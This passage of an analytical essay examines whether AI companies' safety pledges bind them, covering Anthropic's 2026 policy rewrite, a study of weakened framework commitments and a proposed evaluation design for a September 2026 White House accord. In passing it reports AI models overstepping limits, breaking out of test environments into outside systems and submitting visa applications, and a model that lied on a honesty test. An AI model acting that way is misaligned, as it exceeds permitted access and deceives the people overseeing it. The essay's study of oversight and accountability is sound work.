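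- **It has a clear lead.** If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

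Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. A pause would set Anthropic back most in such a race, which the company thinks is likely. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are careful.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and would lower them only if others didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

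In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. The company also publishes safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". These promises are much easier to keep than a promise to pause, so keeping them will be weaker evidence that promises bind the company.

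### Counting what changed

The pause promises take up only a few sentences in long documents. To find out how the rest had changed, Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the 12 published frameworks. The 43 versions include files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Seven companies had issued at least two numbered or dated versions.

Zhu then examined 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions:

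1. Find every sentence in which the company commits itself to a practice, however weakly.
2. Look for the same commitment in the next version, and for new commitments that have no earlier counterpart.
3. Count a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what has to follow from a result.
4. Check whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

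For example, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu coded this as a material weakening that Microsoft had only partially announced, because someone reading the changelog would learn that the timing had changed but not that the reviews could become less frequent.

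Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. If the 173 new commitments are included and each counts as a strengthening, that share falls to just under half. Neither figure measures how much safety the companies gave up, because Microsoft's less frequent reviews count the same as the end of Anthropic's promise to pause.

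xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes that readers could compare with a company's explanation. In the table, a change is "not fully identified" if the company omitted it or only hinted at it, and "not identified at all" if the company omitted it altogether.

| Change | Number | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|
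| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Companies described changes that weakened their safety frameworks less fully than changes that strengthened them. But they were about equally likely to omit either kind, so the difference comes from changes they mentioned vaguely.

A company can't lose much reputation by weakening a promise if nobody notices. But the changes to the pause promises were more visible than most. Anthropic explained its 2026 change at length, and OpenAI and Meta listed theirs in their changelogs. The clearest exception is the change Anthropic made in 2024, when it softened its wording.

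The study's main limitation is that no human coded the documents independently of its author, Zhu, whose hypothesis the study tested and who also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. All the later reliability checks also used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose frameworks were under study.

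The models' classifications matched closely on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially. On a test sample, their agreement with Zhu on how far companies had announced their changes was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The contrast between 70 and 52 percent depends on the distinction between full and partial announcement. The figure for changes not identified at all is also unstable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the broader figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

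Some of Zhu's decisions about what counts as a weakening are also debatable. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later replaced "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "from historical rates". Zhu coded this as a weakening because the threshold lost its number. A critic could object that "2x" was only an example, and that Zhu's rules usually treat changes to examples as immaterial. But the new wording also drops the reference years, which makes the threshold harder to check.

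Zhu had no comparison group, such as revisions of safety standards in another industry. Perhaps most organisations describe their revisions this loosely.

### How the Future of Life Institute found a retreat

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the source of the best-known finding that companies have retreated. Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the areas they knew best. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

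The finding comes from the experts' written comments. None of the four indicators for safety frameworks specifically measures whether a company has weakened a promise. The institute reports in its summary that "reviewers" believe the four companies' retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In its detailed results, it attributes that phrase to a single reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. It also attributes the criticism of the other three companies, including the judgement that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promises, to one reviewer.

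The framework texts support the finding that companies retreated from promises to pause, but assessments of how strong the language is reflect the opinion of only one or two experts. METR, for instance, still credited Google DeepMind in December 2025 with conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in 2026, so METR and the reviewer may have judged different versions.

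Even after the retreat, Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, and the highest overall grade, a C+. A company that expected such grades could reasonably conclude that openly withdrawing a major promise would do little harm to its standing with expert graders.

### Did the promises ever bind?

One interpretation is that the promises never bound the companies, because they could rewrite them at any time and did so before keeping them became burdensome. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The opposite interpretation is that a company rewrites a promise only if breaking it would have consequences for it. If nobody cared, Anthropic could have left the old text on its website and ignored it.

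Both interpretations contain some truth, as a simple model shows. Suppose a company would lose K by keeping a promise, B by breaking it openly, and R by rewriting it first, and chooses the smallest loss. If it rewrites the promise, R must be smaller than both K and B. Breaking the promise openly would therefore have hurt the company, but the company would have kept the promise only if doing so meant a loss smaller than R.

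Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose $40 million by breaking a promise and $10 million by rewriting it. If it has promised new safeguards that cost $5 million, it will build them, because that is cheaper than rewriting the promise. If it has also promised a pause that would cost $100 million, it will rewrite that promise. The same policy then changes what the company does about safeguards but not about pausing. If rewriting cost only $1 million, the company wouldn't build the safeguards either, unless it had other reasons to.

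The model leaves out honest changes of mind. A company may learn that keeping a promise would do harm, and rewrite it even if it would be easy to keep. Anthropic made this kind of argument about careless competitors, although the argument also suits its commercial interests.

Companies also have ways to avoid a promise without rewriting it. Gallagher describes three cases:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable at cyberattacks. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.
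- **Google** released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system the same month without publishing new risk tests. It first said that the tests of an earlier model applied, and later that it had run additional ones.
- **xAI** set a rule in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the rule didn't cover a model designed for coding.

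According to Zhu's comparison, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk in June 2026 and published no explanation. The company had apparently found it easy to set the limit aside even before replacing it, so the limit can't have constrained it much.

Anthropic's slower and more public revision suggests that it expected an open breach to do it more harm. Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with California's new law, so it was probably less worried about legal penalties than about its reputation among its staff and supporters.

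Three kinds of evidence would show how strongly Anthropic's old promise bound it. The best would be a costly action that the company took only because of the policy, such as delaying a finished model until its safeguards were ready. Researchers could also apply the old rules to every model Anthropic has released since February 2026. If any of them would have triggered a pause, the rewrite changed what the company was free to do; otherwise, the old promise remains untested. Finally, if the old policy had been driving spending on safeguards, that spending should fall below what the policy required.

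Events since the rewrite show that some restraint doesn't depend on a promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, among the systems that developers judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Yet Anthropic had dropped its promise by then, and Williams and Freund note that the old policy had never made cyberattacks a formal risk category. Anthropic's caution over Mythos suggests that it might have taken some of its earlier precautions without a promise. But restricting access to a model is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused.

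### What insiders can add

Employees see delayed launches and budget arguments that outsiders rarely see, so they may know what the company would have done without its policy. But their reputations, and often their wealth, depend on the company, which gives them reasons to describe the policy favourably.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the policy had made it develop stronger safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built increasingly accurate filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It also claimed that its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

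Anthropic is in a good position to know why it built the filters, and the example is specific enough to check. But it might well have given the same explanation even if it had planned the filters anyway. Anthropic mentions that some other companies have built similar filters. They may have been copying Anthropic, which would be spillover from its policy, or they and Anthropic may all have been responding to the same danger.

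Anthropic also acknowledged that it had expected clear thresholds but found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Even a sincere company will find it hard to enforce a promise to pause at a threshold if nobody can tell when a model has reached it.

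Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is some evidence that the promise had force inside Anthropic, because staff would not have felt this pressure if they had expected the company to ignore its own threshold. It also suggests that the promise could have affected what the company reported about its models instead of how safely it developed them.

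The admission is less damaging to Karnofsky's side than it seems, because he was arguing that the old policy had bad effects and that Anthropic should replace it. Another part of his defence is evidence that the promise to pause was weak. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi takes him to mean that Anthropic shouldn't slow down merely because it can't protect its most capable models from theft. If Anthropic's leaders already held that view under the old policy, they would probably have rewritten the promise whenever it required a long pause. Williams and Freund had also thought a pause was unlikely.

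Critics reply that Anthropic's staff gave a very different impression in earlier years. thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, as saying that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Hubinger has since said he meant that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

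These recollections are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended, because employees may have misunderstood or oversold the policy, but they are better evidence of what some staff believed. That belief could have changed their work even if the chief executive would never have agreed to a pause. For example, a security team might have treated a threshold as a real deadline.

The testimony of Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, deserves more weight because it reflects badly on both him and the company. thezvi quotes him as saying that he and other employees had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than made sense, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas also dates internal discussion of something like version 3.0 to January 2025, more than a year before its release. Anthropic was therefore considering a looser policy when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards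 in May 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic following its written rules until it changed them, though it may also have wanted those safeguards for other reasons.

Internal records could test these accounts. Launch schedules would show whether a company delayed a model until its safeguards were ready, and budget requests would show whether managers paid for the filters because of the ASL-3 standard. Drafts of capability assessments might be the most valuable. If staff first concluded that a model had crossed a threshold and changed their minds after learning the consequences of a pause, the pressure Karnofsky described affected the results.

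Some of these records probably exist already. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports that the company may have broken its policy, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether it followed the main procedures. According to thezvi, Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own. If Anthropic gave a dated copy to an outside body, researchers could later compare it with what the company did if those circumstances arose.

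## The White House Joint Commitment of September 2026: a study that could still be run

Researchers scored most earlier AI pledges months or years after the signing, and nobody had measured a baseline. They could still do better with the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its first deadlines fall on 31 December, and archived web pages and company filings should show much of what the companies were doing before anyone proposed it.

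### What the six companies promised

The accord goes by two names. *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Tom's Hardware) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

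The text takes up one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
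2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Duball pointed out that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

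| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, long before any audit takes place.

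The accord's origins make selection a serious problem. The idea came from a conversation between Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

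A text that a whole industry can accept at a week's notice is unlikely to have much depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Meta in particular had the chance to promise what it already planned to do.

### Other reasons to do the same things

The companies had many other reasons to strengthen their controls in 2026, and the table lists the main ones. The date for the Illinois audits comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

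| Date | Event | Promised actions it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | The EU issues its code of practice, and its duties for general-purpose models begin | Controls, outside evaluation, board oversight |
| January 2026 | California's S.B. 53 takes effect | Controls |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts a law requiring yearly independent audits from 2028 | Hiring an auditor |
| Summer 2026 | Companies disclose that their models broke into outside systems during tests | All four, especially controls on hacking |
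| Late September 2026 | Anthropic's share prospectus leaks, and OpenAI delays its own listing | Auditor, board committee |
| October 2026 | The White House task force tells companies to report incidents | Controls, internal team |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect | Controls |

The security incidents are the most obvious common cause. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments, and Mascellino connects the accord's wording on hacking to those disclosures. OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months earlier. OpenAI would have had good reason to tighten its controls that autumn even if Zuckerberg had never written a draft.

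Stock-market listings are a less obvious rival explanation. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public needs financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors, and it could extend all three to safety fairly easily. Investors were also thinking about safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that OpenAI said it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But preparing to list can't explain new safety committees at Google, Meta or Nvidia, which are already listed.

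The task force is harder to classify. Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord, so the December deadlines are best treated as part of it. The demand for incident reports looks more like a separate cause. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's 120 days end in the first half of February 2027, within two weeks of the accord's second deadline.

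Researchers can limit the influence of the new laws by studying promised actions that no law yet requires. Internal controls are the worst choice, since California already makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The use of an external auditor is a much better choice. S.B. 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire any, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The EU code calls for outside evaluation in many cases and for board-level oversight, but companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did.

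The board committee is also a good choice, because S.B. 53 lets companies decide how to organise their internal governance. But a committee meeting is easy to arrange, and the companies only said they would "aim" to hold one.

If companies do hire auditors in December, the accord may have brought the decision forward by only a year or so, because of the Illinois law. A burst of announcements that month would also be weaker evidence than the rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit, because two new laws take effect the day after this deadline and none did the day after the Paris one.

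### A baseline from before the dinner

Companies may have started changing their behaviour before the day of the signing, which is the obvious baseline. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, one day before its president signed. A baseline on the 29th would treat that decision as made before the accord could influence it.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) dates the idea to the state dinner, so 20 September is a safer baseline. No company could have been preparing for this text by then, although some may have been preparing for their next meeting with Trump. Researchers should also take a measurement at the end of May, before the summer's incidents. Comparing May with September would show which companies were already improving. Von Stein made a similar comparison for countries about to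 accept Article VIII.

Much of the evidence is already public. Archived websites hold old safety frameworks and the reports that companies publish with new models. Listed companies publish the charters of their board committees, and job advertisements show when a company began recruiting for an internal audit team. Researchers should save all of this soon, since companies sometimes replace documents without saying so. They should save the accord and its deadlines too, because the White House published them on social media, which is a poor place to keep an official record.

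A careful baseline will probably show that some signers had already done part of what they promised. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic had an outside reviewer checking its main procedures about once a year. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, so it would have received full marks on a question such as "Does the company have a board committee on safety?" before the accord existed. A better question is whether the committee receives reports from an external auditor.

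### Scoring rules that nobody can adjust later

Researchers should publish their indicators and scoring rules before 31 December. Otherwise they could choose, perhaps without meaning to, a definition of "auditor" that produces the result they expect. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator". If testing a model before release is enough, Google had already met the commitment, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an auditor has to examine whether the company's controls work, Google may not have had one. Both definitions are defensible, but they would lead to very different estimates of the accord's effect.

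The rules also have to define what counts as the company. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which mostly builds rockets and satellites, so the relevant committee may sit on SpaceX's board. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, so some indicators may not apply to it. Researchers should specify in advance whether to leave those out. Wang and colleagues gave automatic passes in such cases, which raised their averages.

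Each practice needs two dates: when it began and when the company first disclosed it. That way, disclosing an existing auditor doesn't count as hiring a new one.

As far as possible, scorers should not know which company they are scoring. An assistant could remove the date and the names of companies, products and executives from each document. Hiding the date may matter more, because scorers may expect improvement in a document they know came out after the signing. Scorers who follow the field will still recognise some companies by their vocabulary, such as Anthropic's "AI Safety Level". Researchers can check how well the names were hidden by asking scorers to guess the company each time. With 12 companies, random guesses would be right about 8 percent of the time. Two people should score every document separately, and researchers should report how often they agreed, corrected for chance.

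### Microsoft, Amazon and a second pledge

Microsoft and Amazon are the best comparison companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies develop large models, published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and face the same American laws as the signers. Trump posted the seating chart, so researchers have at least a rough record of which companies had a chance to sign. Sponsors of AI pledges rarely provide such a record.

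The value of the comparison depends on why the two companies didn't sign. If their lawyers needed more than a week, the companies are an almost ideal comparison group. If the companies objected to outside auditors, they would probably have been slower to hire one whether or not the commitment existed.

To reach six non-signers, the study would have to add weaker matches, such as Apple, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. Apple and IBM are less active at the frontier, while Cohere and Mistral are much smaller than most signers and based outside the United States. Chinese developers would be even worse matches, because nationality seems to have strongly influenced who published a framework after Seoul.

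In early December 2026, Microsoft signed a different pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland. They were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations. LaCasse also names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google as signers. The ten principles include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and a commitment to human control. It isn't clear how binding the principles are.

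These principles could make Microsoft more open about its safety work, so comparing the accord's signers with Microsoft would understate the accord's effect. Ending the study before December wouldn't solve this, because negotiations on the principles began about two months earlier, within a week or two of the White House lunch.

Specific indicators make it easier to separate the effects of the two pledges. A general principle about transparency could influence almost anything a company publishes, but it is much less likely to make Microsoft hire an auditor who reports to its board. Researchers could also use the full list of signers to group companies by whether they signed both pledges, one or neither, though most of these groups would contain only a few companies.

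### Promised and unpromised practices

The strongest feasible comparison extends difference-in-differences by using practices that the accord doesn't mention. For every company, researchers would measure how far the promised practices improved and subtract the improvement in the unpromised ones. They would then compare this gap between signers and non-signers:

effect = (change in promised − change in unpromised, signers) − (change in promised − change in unpromised, non-signers)

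The table shows how this works with invented figures for the share of practices in place.

| | September 2026 | September 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers, promised practices | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| Signers, unpromised practices | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Non-signers, promised practices | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Non-signers, unpromised practices | 30% | 40% | +10 |

Promised practices rose 25 points more than other practices among signers and 10 points more among non-signers, so the estimated effect of the accord is 15 points. Looking only at the rise in signers' promised practices would have put the effect at 40 points.

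Subtracting the unpromised practices removes the effect of anything that made a signer more careful in general, such as a frightening security incident. Subtracting the non-signers' gap removes the effect of anything that made the promised practices more common across the industry, such as the coming audits in Illinois.

The unpromised practices should take about as much effort as the promised ones and be as easy to observe, and other new rules shouldn't cover them. That excludes incident reports and whistleblower protection, which state laws already cover, and energy use, because the Dumfries principles cover the environment. Reasonable candidates include paying outsiders who find safety flaws, giving independent researchers free access to models, and promising not to sue them for testing a model without permission.

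The main assumption is that, without the accord, adoption of promised practices would have grown relative to other practices by the same amount among signers and non-signers. The May and September measurements offer a partial check, since the gap between the two kinds of practice should have changed equally in both groups over the summer. Preparing for a stock-market listing could violate the assumption, because it gives companies more reason to add auditors and board committees than rewards for finding flaws, and most of the companies affected are signers. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation without Anthropic, OpenAI and any other company that is preparing to list or has recently listed.

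The formula also assumes that the accord doesn't affect the unpromised practices. If a signer moves staff from its reward scheme to its new audit team, the reward scheme gets worse and the formula counts that loss as part of the accord's benefit. If the audit team also improves the reward scheme, the formula understates the benefit.

A company that already has a practice can't improve on it either. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. If a reward scheme were the only unpromised practice, any progress Microsoft made on audits would look like promised practices improving more than unpromised ones, which would lower the estimate for the signers.

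### What twelve companies can show

With so few companies, the usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable. A permutation test is a better option, and it is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Calculate the difference between the six signers and the six non-signers.
2. Pretend that a different six of the 12 companies had signed, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this for every possible group of six.
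4. Find the share of groupings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the one-sided p-value.

There are 924 ways to choose six signers from 12 companies. If every signer improved more than every non-signer, only the real grouping would produce so large a difference, and the p-value would be 1/924, or about 0.001, the smallest the test can give. With three signers and three non-signers, there are only 20 groupings, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05. Comparing the six signers with just Microsoft and Amazon gives 28 groupings and a minimum of about 0.036.

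Suppose all six signers hire an auditor and two of the six non-signers do. The p-value is then 28/924, or 0.03. If one signer fails to hire an auditor, the p-value rises to 112/924, or 0.12. A single company's decision can move the result across the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though the gap between the groups is still 50 percentage points. Adding indicators wouldn't help much, because 30 scores for each company would still be evidence about only 12 companies.

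Even a p-value of 0.001 wouldn't rule out selection. The test treats every group of six companies as equally likely to have signed, but one signer wrote the text and another recruited supporters. If the six signers were the only companies already planning to hire auditors, the groups would separate perfectly and the p-value would be 0.001 even if the accord had no effect.

Researchers can calculate how much selection would undermine a perfect result. Suppose six of the 12 companies were going to improve anyway, and each had five times the odds of signing that the others had. Exactly those six would then be the signers about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if all 12 had equal odds. If their odds were ten times as high, it would happen about 14 percent of the time. Selection this strong is quite plausible, since having an open capital account was about as closely linked to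 accepting Article VIII.

### Interviews and forecasts

Since statistics can't remove selection, researchers also need evidence about what each company would have done otherwise. They should interview staff at Microsoft and Amazon as well as at the signers, and ask for dated documents to back up what people remember.

Audit firms may be even better sources, because they know when a company first contacted them and have less reason than the company to exaggerate the accord's influence. If OpenAI asked for bids in August, the accord can't have caused the search, though it may have hastened the contract. If an audit firm heard from all six signers in October and from no one else, that would be much stronger evidence of an effect.

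Independent forecasters can roughly estimate what the companies would have done without the accord. Researchers would give them a file on each of the six companies as it stood on 20 September and ask how likely that company was to hire a safety auditor by 31 December if there were no accord. If the average answer is 40 percent, the forecasters expect that 2.4 of the six would have hired one anyway. If all six do hire one, the estimated effect of the accord is 3.6 companies, or 60 percentage points.

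Nobody can check that forecast directly, but the same people can forecast what Microsoft, Amazon and the other non-signers will do, and researchers can check those forecasts in January. If non-signers hire auditors at a rate 20 percentage points higher than predicted, the forecasters probably underestimated the general trend. Raising their figure for signers from 40 to 60 percent would reduce the estimated effect to 40 points. This correction assumes that forecasters make similar errors about both groups and that the accord didn't push non-signers into hiring auditors too. Researchers should collect the forecasts before the December deadline, since people who know the outcome tend to think it was always likely.

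Language models could also forecast what would have happened without the accord. A model whose training data end before September 2026 contains no information about the accord, so later events can't influence its forecast. Its accuracy would need the same check against non-signers, and using models from several companies would be wise because signers make many of the best ones.

### Randomising the requests for evidence

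Researchers could still randomise when each signer is asked about the accord, although it is too late to randomise who signed it. For example, a university could publicly ask three of the six signers, chosen by lot, for evidence that they have hired an auditor, and ask the other three two months later. If the first three publish more than the others during those two months, the request probably caused the difference. However, there are only 20 ways to choose the first three, so the p-value can't go below 0.05, and the companies asked later could see the first requests and prepare.

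Randomising practices would provide more data. Researchers could list 12 practices, ask each company about six of them, chosen by a separate random draw for each company, and compare those six with the six they didn't ask that company about. A company asked about its auditor might decide to publish everything at once, which would hide some of the effect.

Both designs measure the effect of a reminder on a company that has already signed. They can't show what signing did, and the reminders are likely to affect disclosure more than conduct. Researchers could still use the designs to test the theory that pledges work through reputation, by sending the same requests to non-signers such as Microsoft and Amazon. If the theory is right, signers should respond more strongly, because only they would be breaking their word by having nothing to show. If non-signers responded just as readily, public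 scrutiny would seem to matter more than the promise.

The White House would have to randomise invitations to measure the effect of signing. Suppose it decided to extend the accord to 20 more companies, invited ten of them at random in spring and made the rest wait until autumn. If six of the ten signed, and three more companies hired auditors in the invited group than in the waiting group, the invitation would have raised the share of companies hiring auditors by 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the 60 percent that signed gives an effect of 50 points on companies that sign when invited, provided that the invitation didn't affect hiring at the four that refused. The waiting companies would also have to be unaware that they would be invited later, or they might hire auditors early or put off hiring them. With ten companies in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a very large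 effect.
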